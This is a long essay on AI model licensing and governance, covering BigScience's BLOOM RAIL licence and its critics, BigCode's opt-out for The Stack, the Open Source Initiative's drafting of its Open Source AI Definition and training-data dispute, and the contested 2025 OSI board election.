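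Clause 7, the most unusual part of the licence, reserved BigScience's right to restrict, remotely or otherwise, any use that broke the terms. It also required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. BigScience had in mind a serious failure discovered only after release. In practice the clause could do little, because BigScience had no way to change or disable weights on someone's own computer.

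Kilcher's bots would have broken this licence if he had built them on BLOOM, because they posted machine-written text without disclosing it, and much of it was abusive. BigScience would have had grounds to complain to him and to Hugging Face, but only after the posts had gone out and it had noticed them.

### Objections and replies

BigScience invited comments on a public page, *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*. A researcher with the username murawaki objected to clause e, on disclosing machine-written text. Murawaki worked on linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text and might help people evade censors. A label saying a machine wrote the text would defeat the purpose. A BigScience member thanked murawaki and promised to discuss the objection with the others. The objection is a good one, because a rule meant to prevent deception also covers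 people who deceive censors for good reasons.

Users also objected to clause 7, because they could read it as requiring them to pay for every upgrade, even to a worse model. Kilcher proposed a version without that requirement, OpenRAIL++-M, which the RAIL Initiative lists among the available licences. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022, adapted the BLOOM licence and deleted the clauses on disclosure and impersonation. BigScience published a general version for any model that same month and kept both clauses.

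RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* advises people whose use is restricted but harmless to ask the licensor for an exception. That is workable when the licensor is a company with a legal department, but BLOOM's licensor is "the participants of BigScience", more than 1,000 people who never formed a legal entity and whose project had largely wound down before the model came out.

The same gap affects enforcement. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Mitchell (2023) asked who could enforce the restrictions that the licence required companies to include as an "enforceable provision". If a company improved a BigScience model and a customer used the result to harass somebody, Mitchell could not tell whether the victim or BigScience could sue, or whether the company had to act. He also found it unclear whether requiring users to "comply" meant warning them, threatening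 them or taking them to court. He thought a stronger licence could easily have required companies to enforce the terms and report suspected violations, and let victims sue. Because the licence lacked such terms, he wondered how much of its aim was to express concern.

The RAIL Initiative replies that enforcement is up to whoever released the model, and that the restrictions deter some people even if nobody sues. It suggests sending a friendly message first, then asking the hosting site to remove the offending model, and going to court only in exceptional cases. Asking the hosting site may be the most realistic option, because the site can act in hours, as Hugging Face eventually did with GPT-4chan. But it can remove only what people share publicly, and most of the uses that BLOOM's license prohibits would happen in private.

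### Why open-source bodies say no

The BLOOM licence violates point 6 of both the DFSG and OSI's Open Source Definition, which bans restrictions on fields of endeavour. OSI later judged that BLOOM fails its AI definition for the same reason. The licences' supporters don't dispute this, and the RAIL Initiative says in its FAQ that these are not open source licences. It still calls them "open" because people may use, change and sell the models for any purpose the licences don't prohibit.

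The Open Source Initiative (OSI) hosted a debate on whether OpenRAIL licenses should count as open source, summarised in *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*. Some argued against diluting the term "open source" and suggested "responsible source" for models with use restrictions. In *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, a guest article on OSI's website, Tarkowski thought the debate should focus on whether to revise open licensing to include responsible use, rather than on the label. He also acknowledged the view of Wikimedia's John Weitzmann that use restrictions don't work.

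Free-software advocates have been firmer. Singhal (2024), in *Codes Bound by Ethics*, a talk for the Free Software Foundation Europe, treated the licences as a growing body of non-free terms. In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation called them nonfree and unethical. It argued that they don't require companies to release what would give users control, such as the training data, the settings or the source code (quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*). A company can adopt one, keep everything else secret and advertise its ethics. The foundation prefers to fight injustice through free software that people can improve together.

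That objection is right about companies, but it is a weak reason to refuse the licence. Apache 2.0 doesn't require anyone to publish source code either, and the foundation accepts it as a free licence. BigScience also published its code and nearly half of its datasets without the licence obliging it to. The stronger reason to refuse is that developers combine thousands of components, and every product that includes a RAIL model would have to carry that model's list of forbidden uses. A project under an ordinary open-source licence can't include such a model and keep its own terms for the whole. If authors of ordinary software added similar lists, nobody could be sure how they were allowed to use a system like Debian.

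In *BigScience BLOOM Responsible AI License (RAIL) 1.0*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, the builders write that an open licence does not in itself make use responsible. They concede that openness and responsibility may conflict, but say they are "not mutually exclusive". They see a licence as one tool alongside documentation, the charter and regulation.

Many developers adopted behavioural use clauses, but it is hard to tell whether the clauses work. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) reports that a study led by Daniel McDuff, who has worked on the licences, found that the share of models with such terms rose from almost nothing to over 20 per cent in the 18 months from mid-2022. Large developers with their own restrictive licences drove part of that growth. The 2025 paper mainly argues that people still need tools to track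 whether anyone obeys the clauses. Adoption shows that the terms suited publishers, but it is weak evidence about misuse.

### BigCode and the right to be removed

BigScience ended its organised work with a workshop on 27 May 2022, and several smaller projects grew out of it. The largest was BigCode, which Hugging Face and ServiceNow launched that September to train models that write code. BigCode kept the use restrictions but learned from the complaints about them. The RAIL Initiative expected BigCode's licence to drop the duty to update the model and add restrictions specific to code. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* allowed people to redistribute the model under any agreement that included the responsible-use clauses.

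BigCode's main contribution was a procedure for selecting training data and letting programmers remove their code from it. It collected code from public repositories on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, and kept mainly files under permissive licences, which let others reuse code with few conditions. It published the result as a dataset, The Stack. Programmers could enter their username in a search tool called "Am I in The Stack?" to see which of their repositories the dataset contained, and then ask for removal. BigCode left that code out of the next version, which it used to train its later models.

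An opt-out treats silence as agreement, much like Apache's lazy consensus. But Apache's contributors are on the mailing list where proposals appear, while a programmer with code on GitHub may never have heard of BigCode.

Removing code from The Stack did not change models that BigCode had already trained on it, or older versions that people had downloaded. BigCode asked those people to switch to the latest version. Users had resisted the same kind of request in the BLOOM licence, but here it protected programmers who wanted their code removed.

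BigCode released StarCoder in May 2023 and StarCoder2 in February 2024, both with use restrictions. Its opt-out let people check the training data for their own work and have it removed before training, which few other makers of large models have allowed.

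## The Open Source Initiative writes a definition, 2022 to 2024

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) wanted a single test for all AI models, unlike the release terms that BigScience and BigCode wrote for their own. Its definition of open-source software requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer to edit, and in 2022 OSI set out to determine what that form is for an AI system.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began its work on the definition with a research project called "Deep Dive: AI", according to its final report to its board. It recorded podcast interviews with guests including Debian's Mo Zhou and EleutherAI's Connor Leahy, and held four online panels. Its first report, in early 2023, concluded that the traditional view of software licensing could not cover something as complicated as an AI system. In September 2023, OSI added 18 webinars with 37 speakers.

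In early 2023 OSI proposed a process like the one that produced version 3 of the GPL, which would run through 2024 and end in 2025. The organisations it approached all thought this was too slow. They feared that "Open Source AI" would become a generic label, and that EU regulators would write their own definition without consulting the community. The EU was then preparing its AI Act, which makes exceptions for open-source AI, so the meaning of the term would affect companies' legal duties.

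The board set a deadline of October 2024 and two conditions for the text. Developers, deployers, end users and people affected by AI decisions all had to support it, and it had to include examples, based on current practice, of AI systems that qualified. The second condition favoured a moderate rule, because a definition that no existing model could meet would have had no such examples.

### Volunteers and the four freedoms

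In autumn 2023 OSI hired Do Big Good, a firm that specialises in co-design, or making decisions together with the people they will affect. Mer Joyce of Do Big Good ran the process. Participants in workshops in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa rewrote the GNU Project's four freedoms for AI. Their wording remains in the final text, which states that people may inspect a system's components and change its output.

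OSI did not ask these first participants to make their names public, and later called this a lapse in transparency. People who could not travel complained that the workshops excluded them, so OSI moved the work online in 2024 and used a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation to recruit more widely.

More than 50 volunteers from about 30 countries took part. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) estimated that 31 per cent of them developed open-source AI, 46 per cent deployed it and 90 per cent used it. Over 40 per cent were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, and over 30 per cent were women, transgender or nonbinary. They joined in a personal capacity, though their employers were involved to varying degrees. *Why Artificial Intelligence needs to be Open Source?* lists those employers, which include Meta, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Creative Commons, EleutherAI and the Apache Software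 Foundation.

### How the working groups voted

The four freedoms don't settle what a maker has to publish, and months of discussion about training data had made no progress. In early 2024, OSI instead took a list of the parts of an AI system and asked four groups of volunteers which ones people need to exercise those freedoms.

The list came from a draft of the Model Openness Framework, a Linux Foundation project that grades models in three classes according to how much their makers release. LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2025) defines 17 components, including datasets, model architecture, weights, evaluation results and documentation, and states which classes require each one. A key difference between the classes is whether the maker shares the training data. OSI borrowed the list of components but not the grades, because it wanted a definition that a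 system either meets or doesn't.

Each group examined one system. Pythia is a family of language models that EleutherAI released under a permissive licence, along with its data. BLOOM and Meta's Llama 2 both had restrictive licences, but BLOOM came with extensive documentation and Llama 2 with little. OpenCV is an open-source library for computer vision. Some forum members objected that Llama 2 could never qualify as open source and that studying it wasted time. OSI replied that it wanted varied systems and that licences didn't matter yet, because the groups were only identifying components.

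OSI's final report lists eight members of the Llama 2 group. Davide Testuggine and Jonathan Torres worked for Meta. The others were Zhou, the former Debian leader Stefano Zacchiroli, Roman Shaposhnik of the Apache Software Foundation, Ezequiel Lanza of Intel, Bastien Guerry of the French government's digital directorate, and the consultant Victor Lu. Danish Contractor, who had worked on BLOOM's governance, was in the BLOOM group, and three EleutherAI staff were in the Pythia group.

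Members voted on whether people needed each component to use, study, modify or share the system, marking their votes with their initials in a public spreadsheet. According to the *Report from OpenCV working group*, the group agreed that members should vote based on their own preferences and beliefs about openness, so they did not apply a shared technical test.

OSI then added up each component's votes across all four groups and all four freedoms, and compared the total with the average for all components. A component with more than twice the average was "required", and one with between 1.5 and 2 times the average was "likely required". The *Report on working group recommendations* gave these results on 1 March:

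| Rating | Votes compared with the average | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Required | More than 2 times | Training, validation and testing code; inference code; architecture; weights; supporting libraries and tools |
| Likely required | 1.5 to 2 times | Code that prepares the data |
| Maybe required | 1 to 1.5 times | Training datasets; testing datasets; usage documentation; research paper |
| Likely not required | 0.5 to 1 times | Model card; evaluation code; validation and benchmarking datasets; other data documentation |
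| Not required | Less than 0.5 times | Data card, technical report, sample outputs and four others |

The vote alone did not decide where OSI drew the line. When Zacchiroli asked where the line would be, the answer was below "likely required", because there was "a pretty big drop-off" in votes after that point. According to its final report, however, OSI drew the line arbitrarily to test what would happen if training datasets were not compulsory.

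### The extra option and the recount

Members of the Llama 2 group could vote -1 to mark a component as unnecessary. OSI then dropped this option because it seemed to complicate the voting, so members of the other three groups could only support a component or stay neutral. When OSI added the results together, a -1 from the Llama 2 group cancelled a vote of support from another group.

Nobody raised the discrepancy until September 2024, when a forum member, samj, checked the spreadsheet. In the forum thread *We heard you*, Nick of the OSI team had put the total for training datasets at 20. Leaving out the -1 votes, samj counted 28, of which 11 came from the BLOOM group, 10 from OpenCV, 4 from Pythia and 3 from Llama 2. According to samj, one of the two Meta employees had voted against requiring data every time, and Zacchiroli had cast more -1 votes than anyone else. Zacchiroli was surprised,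 because he had consistently voted that people need the training data to study and modify a system. He wrote that the voting system was "nonsense" if his votes had hurt that cause.

Nick later acknowledged that the analysis was correct and apologised, saying that OSI should have counted every -1 as zero. According to the final report, OSI recalculated the totals and got the same results.

The vote totals published by the critic samj support OSI on training datasets. They averaged 19.6 votes across 27 components, so a component needed about 29.4 votes to be "likely required". Training datasets had 28, two votes short. The shortfall grows to about five votes if one combines the rows for training, validation and testing code, which some groups had split.

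The split rows also weaken another of samj's arguments, that OSI required training code even though it had fewer votes than training datasets. The combined row for training, validation and testing code had 25 votes, but a separate row for training code had another 13. When samj used a clustering algorithm to sort the components into two groups, training datasets fell in the upper group. With three groups they fell in the middle one, so their rating depended on where someone chose to put the cut-off.

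The recount could not fix a more basic flaw in the method. An open system has to offer all four freedoms, so a component is required if people need it for even one of them. OSI added the votes across freedoms, which favours components that are useful for several freedoms over a component that is essential for one. Of the 28 votes for training datasets, 15 were about studying the system and only 6 about modifying it. The four groups had 32 listed members, so roughly half of them thought that nobody could properly study a system without its data. The Pythia group's four votes for datasets were all about study rather than modification, although EleutherAI had published the data itself.

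Zacchiroli had been arguing since March that the vote showed an even split rather than a consensus. Stefano Maffulli, OSI's executive director, agreed in September that it had not shown a consensus under any method of counting. He wrote that the process was meant to be inclusive and representative but "was not supposed to be democratic", and that the vote had only supplied a hypothesis to test. Zacchiroli thought that leaving out the data was a political decision that OSI was entitled to make, but he asked OSI to stop attributing it to the working groups. OSI's published answers to common questions still cite the groups' suggestion that code matters more than data for modifying a system.

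The public ballots exposed how individuals had voted, and one participant thought OSI should have disguised the voters' initials. But the ballots also allowed an outsider to find the mistake.

### Data information and the case against requiring the data

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published draft 0.0.6, the first to reflect the vote, on 10 March 2024. In it, OSI required detailed information about the training data but listed the datasets themselves among the optional components, whose release was "appreciated". By draft 0.0.8, in May, OSI had named this requirement "data information" and specified that the information had to be good enough for a skilled person to recreate a substantially equivalent system "using the same or similar data".

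The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* compares the definition's rule on training data to cooking. The maker has to disclose all the ingredients, where they came from and how to prepare the dish, but does not have to supply the ingredients. OSI's case is mostly legal. Programmers can usually license their own code to anyone, but large datasets contain material that belongs to other people, and it may be legal to train on that material but not to pass it on.

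Maffulli gave the clearest example in All Things Open's *For the good of us all*. European copyright exceptions let developers copy protected works to train AI, but not redistribute them. If an open model had to come with its data, a developer in the EU would have to break the law or give up the exceptions, which its closed competitors could still use.

The law also differs between countries and changes over time. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, a text collection that went offline after a claim of copyright infringement. OSI thinks sharing the Pile is probably legal in Japan and may or may not be legal in the EU. In the United States, the question was before the courts. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, published Dolma, the dataset for its OLMo models, under a restrictive licence and later a permissive one. OSI saw the same legal doubts about Dolma. It asked whether a model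 whose data are legal only in Japan would be open source only in Japan. It also asked whether a model would stop being open source if a court later had its data removed, and what would then happen to the programs that used it.

Some training methods never produce a dataset that anyone could publish. In federated learning, many phones or hospitals each train a copy of the model on their own records and send back only the changes to the weights. If a rule required releasing the training data, such a model could never be open source, even if its makers published everything they had.

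OSI also thought that the rule would favour secretive companies. It suspected that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had trained on the same questionable material found in the Pile, but this is hard to prove because they do not publish their data, while developers who disclosed theirs risked being sued. If open models could use only data that anyone may redistribute, they would always have smaller datasets than closed models, and no open-source model could be trained on private medical records. OSI expected the rule to confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

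Critics proposed publishing artificial data in place of anything the maker could not share, which OSI called expensive and untested at scale. They also proposed requiring every component to be open. OSI answered that even the GNU Project makes exceptions, since the GPL lets programmers leave out the source code of the operating system's standard components. That comparison is weak because the GPL's exception covers things users normally already have, whereas they don't have a hospital's records and can't get them.

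The argument about datasets that become illegal is much stronger, because whether a model counts as open should not depend on a lawsuit over a file on somebody else's server. The medical argument is also sound, but it helps fewer people than it seems to. OSI says that a good description would let another hospital assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. A volunteer without patient records could not rebuild the model from that description, so the freedom to retrain such systems belongs mostly to institutions that already have similar data.

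Open Future, a European think tank that worked with OSI on a workshop about data, mostly accepted the practical argument. In *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), Open Future says there is not enough openly licensed material to train large models and nearly all open developers rely on text scraped from the web. But it would have preferred a graded standard like the Model Openness Framework, or a different name, to reserve "open source" for models that come with open data. Other critics went further and kept objecting after the definition came out.

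### Reviewing 13 systems

In May 2024 OSI asked volunteers to test the draft on real systems. It wanted to know whether a definition that did not require datasets would include Pythia but exclude Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and xAI's Grok. Volunteers signed up to review 13 systems. For each required component, they had to find the licence, research paper or other document that granted rights or gave the necessary information, and link to it in a public spreadsheet.

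Most of the reviewers could not finish. They had to search for the documents themselves, usually without help from the system's developers, and could not find many of them. Sometimes one component corresponded to several files with different terms. The final report gives no verdict on three of the 13 systems (OpenCV, Arctic and Viking), but it does give one on BigCode's StarCoder2, which was not among the 13.

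| Result | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI); OLMo (Allen Institute for AI); Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360); T5 (Google) |
| Would pass with a different licence | BLOOM (BigScience); StarCoder2 (BigCode); Falcon (Technology Innovation Institute) |
| Failed for lack of required components | Llama 2 (Meta); Grok (xAI); Phi-2 (Microsoft); Mixtral (Mistral) |

Some reviews were more independent than others. OSI tried to have at least one outsider review each system, but LLM360, a project that publishes its full training process, certified itself. Three of Pythia's four reviewers worked for EleutherAI. Llama 2 failed even though its reviewers included the two Meta employees from its working group.

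OSI changed its finding on Falcon without explanation. While draft 0.0.8 was current, it reported that Falcon would fail even with an acceptable licence because its maker had not shared data information. In its final report, OSI found that Falcon needed only a new licence to pass. OSI is more cautious in its FAQ, where it says that BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would "probably" pass if their terms changed and that the results are not certifications.

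OSI's test covers more than a model's licence. Although Mixtral's weights were available under Apache 2.0, it failed because Mistral had said very little about how it trained the model. Under the categories in Zhou's Debian draft, Mixtral would have been a ToxicCandy model, meaning one with a free licence and unknown data.

Maffulli concluded that the reviews had confirmed the hypothesis. He also noticed that the developers who published their training and data-processing code were the ones who published their datasets. This makes the test less informative, because if the systems that passed had mostly shared their data anyway, a stricter rule would have given much the same result. The reviews included no medical models and no models trained by federated learning, the cases OSI had used to argue for data information. BLOOM was the best real example of the difference between the two rules,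 since BigScience had documented all its data but could share only part of it. However, BLOOM failed because of its restrictions on use.

The unfinished reviews are one reason OSI does not certify individual systems, since only the makers can readily list all the components and their terms. As a result, no one enforces the "skilled person" standard. The only sure way to check that a description is good enough to rebuild a large model is to rebuild it, which few people can afford.

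### The Paris workshop and the board's decision

OSI called its position on training data the most contentious outcome of the process. On 10 and 11 October 2024 it brought 18 experts from 15 countries to Paris to discuss how to design, license and regulate datasets for open-source AI. They included Zacchiroli, Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, and representatives of Creative Commons and of Common Crawl, which publishes a huge archive of web pages. Alek Tarkowski of Open Future circulated a draft paper in advance. On the first day the participants wrote proposals and voted on which mattered most, and on the second they worked on the details in small groups.

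The workshop came too late to reopen the question of whether a maker must release the data, because OSI had already published a release candidate, a nearly final draft, at the start of the month. OSI described the workshop's paper as complementary to the definition. The paper, which Open Future (2025) published in January, argued that the process had shown that data governance needed more attention.

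The board met in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 27 October. According to the minutes (Open Source Initiative, 2024), nine directors were present and two were absent. OSI's staff had given the board the text, evidence of support, a list of objections and a report on the process. Carlo Piana, the chair, moved to adopt version 1.0, Tracy Hinds seconded, and the other directors present all approved. They included Justin Colannino, who had been a member of the Pythia working group. The meeting took just over an hour. OSI announced the definition the next day at All Things Open, a conference in the same city.

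OSI had planned for at least five representatives from each stakeholder group to endorse the final version. Its list at the launch has five or six organisations under each of developers, deployers and end users, including EleutherAI, Mozilla and Bloomberg. It has only two under "subjects", the people affected by AI decisions, and both are policy organisations, the Digital Public Goods Alliance and OpenForum Europe. Some individual endorsers may also have counted towards that group. Zacchiroli endorsed the definition as an individual. He had written in September that the previous draft could do some good but that a term as broad as "open source AI" ought to require the data.

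In the launch announcement from the Open Source Initiative (2024), Mozilla's Ayah Bdeir argued that an "ideologically pristine" standard that no model builder would meet could backfire. OSI was working to a deadline that its partners had demanded in 2023, and some companies told it that the schedule had not left them time to agree on an official position. In its own review of the process, OSI concluded that the pace had sometimes made it harder to build consensus, and that some people had mistaken the vote for a democratic decision. The board set up a committee to review comments every quarter, and by October 2025 OSI was presenting recommendations for an updated version.

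### What version 1.0 requires

The Open Source Initiative defines an AI system as open source if its makers release it under terms, and in a way, that grant the four freedoms. To exercise those freedoms, people need the preferred form for making modifications. For machine learning, that form has three parts, and the makers must provide all of them.

| Part | What the maker must provide | Terms |
|---|---|---|
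| Data information | A full description of all the training data, including data that the maker cannot share: where they came from, what they cover, and how the maker obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered them. Also a list of all the public data and a list of all the data available from third parties, with where to get each, even if there is a fee | OSI-approved terms |
| Code | All the source code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data | OSI-approved licences |
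| Parameters | The weights and other settings. OSI suggests, as an example, that makers might add copies saved during training | OSI-approved terms |

The data information must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Between draft 0.0.8 and version 1.0, OSI removed the words about using the same or similar data, so the final standard does not specify what data the skilled person would use. However, the final text is much more specific about what the maker has to list.

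OSI uses the word "terms" for weights because nobody yet knows whether copyright protects them. If it doesn't, a licence may be unnecessary, but OSI still expects an explicit statement that the weights are free for everyone to use. A developer may require anyone who releases a modified version to use the same terms, as the GPL does for software.

The requirements also apply to parts of a system. Anyone who wants to call a set of weights "Open Source weights" must also supply the data information and code used to produce them. Weights released alone do not qualify, even under the most permissive licence.

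In its answers to common questions, the Open Source Initiative divides training data into four classes according to what the law allows:

| Class | Meaning | What the maker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone may copy, change and share the data again | Share the data |
| Public | Anyone can inspect the data for as long as they stay available | Say in detail where to get them |
| Obtainable | Anyone can get the data, perhaps by paying | Say in detail where to get them |
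| Unshareable | The maker cannot share the data for a reason it can explain, such as privacy | Describe the data in detail |

The definition itself includes neither the four classes nor the duty to share open data. It requires the maker to describe all the data and say where to find the public data. A maker who used only openly licensed text could therefore argue that a precise list of sources was enough, even though OSI's explanation requires it to share the text. Maffulli had told the forum in September that the intention was for makers to release datasets whenever the law allowed.

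Version 1.0 does not mention safety. Draft 0.0.6 had a section that put ethical, trustworthy and responsible development outside its scope. OSI dropped that section, and its FAQ now calls responsible development a separate conversation and refers readers to principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A developer can still test a model for dangerous abilities, publish the results or decide not to release it. But a developer that releases a model as open source AI must let people use it for any purpose.

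## Opposition to the definition and the disputed board election, 2024 to 2026

No director voted against the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), but many people outside OSI's board rejected it. They objected that a model could count as open source even if its training data was not released, that a second definition weakened the term "open source", and that companies had too much influence over the text. A few months later, some of them ran for OSI's board to repeal it.

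### Arguments over the missing data

Luca Antiga, chief technology officer of Lightning AI, made the basic objection on the day of the launch, in BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024). He argued that if a model's source code is wholly or largely its training data, OSI had created "an open source AI whose source is not open". A model's makers can delete documents from the data, change a filter and train again, but under OSAID outsiders get the code and a description of the data, and have to find or buy the data themselves.

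Antiga also argued that businesses trust software under the Apache 2.0 licence because its authors have promised not to sue them, and that OSAID gives no comparable assurance about data. Antiga expected companies to supplement it with separate terms for data. The argument overstates what Apache 2.0 does. The authors give up some of their own claims but promise nothing about claims from other people, which are the main legal risk for a model trained on text from the web. Publishing the data wouldn't remove that risk either, though it would let a company's lawyers look for problems.

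The Free Software Foundation takes a similar view of what users need. When it rejected the RAIL licences, it listed training data among the things that would give users control.

At a conference in Amsterdam in 2025, Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, and Jordan Maris, its EU policy analyst, repeated the legal argument that OSI had made while drafting the definition. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) includes a new example from Italy, where the state controls the use of images of Michelangelo's *David*.

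Maffulli and Maris also argued that people who build on a model need to know what went into it so they can check it for bias, copyright problems and poisoned data. That is a good argument against releasing weights with no information, but it also supports OSI's critics, because anyone who gets only a description of the data has to trust the model's maker. Someone looking for poisoned documents, which an attacker planted to change the model's behavior, needs the documents themselves.

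In the same talks, OSI described OSAID as requiring the complete training data, or detailed information when the data can't be distributed. The text that the board adopted is weaker. It requires only a description, even for data that the maker could legally share. If OSI amended OSAID to match its own summary, the two sides would have a much smaller disagreement, limited to data that nobody can share, such as medical records.

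### Whether a second definition weakens the first

About a year after the launch, the news site FOSS Force asked two early critics, Bruce Perens and Amanda Brock, whether they had changed their minds, and neither had. Perens co-founded OSI and wrote the original Open Source Definition. Brock runs OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology, and used to sit on OSI's board.

Brock argued that the open-source world already had a working definition and that adding another had begun to undermine it. She had recently seen a Meta-sponsored report that used its own invented definitions of both open source AI and open source software. In her view this "simply wouldn't be happening" if OSI had left the subject alone. She would rather apply existing definitions and licences to the separate parts of an AI system, such as the software and the data, and write a new definition only to fill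 a gap, perhaps for models. OpenUK avoids the phrase "open source AI" wherever it can.

OSI had hoped that a definition for AI would reduce "openwashing", in which companies call things open source when they aren't. A year later, its anniversary report still named openwashing as the problem. Perens said that most AI companies had not accepted OSI's authority, and that Meta was the most glaring example. He thought OSI was using the report to put a good face on what was mostly failure, because the biggest successes in it were cases where makers of proprietary AI had released some of their material.

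OSI accepts part of this. Maffulli and Maris acknowledged that many people still said "open source AI" when they meant only open weights. Brock blamed OSAID for the Meta-sponsored report, but that is hard to justify if openwashing was already common before OSAID, as Perens said. Continued misuse of the term mainly shows that publishing a definition doesn't change the behaviour of companies that gain from ignoring it.

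Perens would simply apply the original definition to AI. That leaves the hardest question open, because point 2 of the original requires source code, and anyone applying it to AI, including critics who disagree with OSI's answer, has to decide what a model's source code is. Carlo Piana, who chaired OSI's board when it adopted OSAID, describes the new text as a way to interpret that point.

Perens also argued that if an AI system remembers a conversation, its user becomes a contributor, and the system could be open source only if users agreed to publish what they told it. This seems mistaken for most systems, because an assistant usually remembers a conversation by saving notes and rereading them later, which leaves the weights unchanged. Those notes are the user's private files, much like letters written in an open-source word processor. The objection does apply when a developer trains the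 model further on users' conversations, because those conversations then become training data.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, endorsed OSAID at its launch, but in August 2026 its president, Mark Surman, introduced Mozilla's own framework for openness in *A New Approach to Open Source AI*. OSI had hoped in 2024 to settle at least what meaningful openness requires, but Surman wrote that people were still debating that, along with where the guardrails should sit and who gets a say in setting them.

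### Whether companies shaped the text

Piana called the drafting process "well-developed, thorough, inclusive and fair" when OSI announced the result. Critics pointed to its corporate participants and sponsors. FOSS Force, which campaigned against OSAID in its coverage, suggested that OSI's corporate sponsors probably liked the definition more than its paying members did.

The simplest version of this charge, that companies shaped the definition to cover their own models, is weak. Employees of Meta, Microsoft and Google took part, but Meta's Llama 2 and Microsoft's Phi-2 both failed OSI's test, and Meta has refused to accept the definition.

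Companies and other partners more plausibly influenced the conditions under which OSI worked, since its partners had asked for the short schedule. But OSI chose the looser rule on data mainly to allow systems whose makers could not share their data, and a volunteer or a hospital could want such a rule as much as a company could.

In *A Vision for OSI's Future*, a candidate statement for the 2025 board election, Piana (2025) rejected the idea that OSI should have waited. Piana argued that the term "open source" had become valuable, that companies would have diluted it while OSI looked for a perfect answer, and that laws such as the EU's AI Act needed a definition immediately. Piana accepted that OSI had to refine OSAID, but thought that walking away from it would be irresponsible. McCoy Smith, a lawyer and fellow candidate, replied that the process had not seemed rushed to him, since Maffulli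 and others had travelled the world collecting comments on the first draft.

### Two candidates run for repeal

In 2025 OSI held advisory votes for three of its twelve board seats, one vote among affiliated organisations and one among individual members. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, ran for an affiliate seat. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat and a former OSI director, ran for an individual seat.

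Kuhn (2025) wrote in *Candidacy for 2025 Open Source Initiative Elections* that four affiliates had nominated him: the Conservancy, the Matrix Foundation, the Perl and Raku Foundation, and the fundraising site snowdrift.coop. He believed no affiliate candidate had ever received so many nominations. Debian, whose volunteers were drafting their own resolution on models without training data, also endorsed him.

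Kuhn and Fontana shared a platform of four proposals, the most important of which was to repeal OSAID. They also proposed rewriting a clause in the agreement that every OSI director signs. The clause required directors to "support publicly all Board decisions", and Kuhn and Fontana thought it stifled dissent.

The two proposals were connected. Even if both men had won, they would have held two of the twelve seats and could not have repealed anything without persuading other directors. Much of their influence would have come from arguing against OSAID in public as directors, which the clause would have forbidden.

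Piana defended the clause as good governance. He argued that directors could disagree in private but had a duty to the organisation, that contradicting it in public damaged its credibility, and that anyone who couldn't accept this should step aside. Smith called this "disagree and commit", a rule he had worked under at a former employer. Many boards have a similar rule, and it makes sense for budgets and hiring. It fits less well when an organisation invites the public to vote for directors, because voters may choose someone for opposing a policy and then can't hear from that person whether they still oppose it.

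### A missed deadline and the wrong number of seats

Luke Faraone, a Debian developer, wanted to run on the same platform, but OSI refused the nomination because it arrived about three hours after the deadline. OSI had counted the deadline in UTC, but its website gave only a date, and it was still the closing day in California, where OSI is based and Faraone lives. Kuhn wrote that the nomination form still worked after the deadline. OSI said that accepting Faraone would be unfair to the other candidates. FOSS Force's *OSI's Questionable Election Returns Questionable Results* reported that OSI had solved a similar problem with polling times a couple of years earlier by keeping the polls open longer.

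OSI had also made a mistake in its January election announcement, which listed one affiliate seat and two individual seats instead of two affiliate seats and one individual seat. It corrected this only after nominations had closed. When it did, it said that a candidate had caught the mistake in time for it to fix the ballots before voting opened, and that it had updated its procedures.

Kuhn (2025), in *Repeated Mistakes Lead to Unfair OSI Elections*, argued that fixing the ballots was not enough, because people had already decided which seats to run for. Debian's leaders thought there was only one affiliate seat and didn't want to run a candidate against Kuhn, so they nominated nobody, and Faraone sought an individual seat instead. Kuhn wrote that if they had known there were two affiliate seats, they would have nominated Faraone for one a week before the deadline. The two mistakes therefore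 combined to keep Faraone off the ballot.

Kuhn asked OSI to reopen nominations for a few days, although he admitted that the mistake helped him because he now faced few competitors for two seats. Chad Whitacre, a candidate for the individual seat, agreed that the mistake affected the election's fairness. In the forum thread *OSI's board of directors in 2025* (2025), he wrote that he was willing to continue but would accept reopening nominations.

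Kuhn also listed several smaller complaints. OSI put the sitting director, Piana, first in the voters' guide without saying how it had chosen the order. The campaign lasted about six and a half days instead of the promised ten. Kuhn had found contacts at 55 of OSI's roughly 76 affiliates and emailed them individually. Within twelve hours of sending the ballots, OSI's staff wrote to affiliates that at least one candidate had been emailing them without their consent. Kuhn said nobody had told candidates they couldn't do this.

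In his main complaints on 3 March, he attributed every problem to honest mistakes and objected to OSI's refusal to correct them. He did not accuse OSI of rigging the election. FOSS Force was harsher, and claimed in April that OSI had corrected the seat count only after voting ended. Its own earlier report and Kuhn's account both contradict this.

### The 47-hour demand

Voting closed on Monday 17 March at 10:00 in California. At 11:01 OSI emailed the candidates who were not already directors. They had 47 hours, until 17:00 UTC on Wednesday, to sign the board agreement if they wanted the board to consider their names. OSI called this "a hard deadline". *Signing Board Agreement Merely To Be Considered for a Directorship?* (Kuhn, 2025) reproduces the message.

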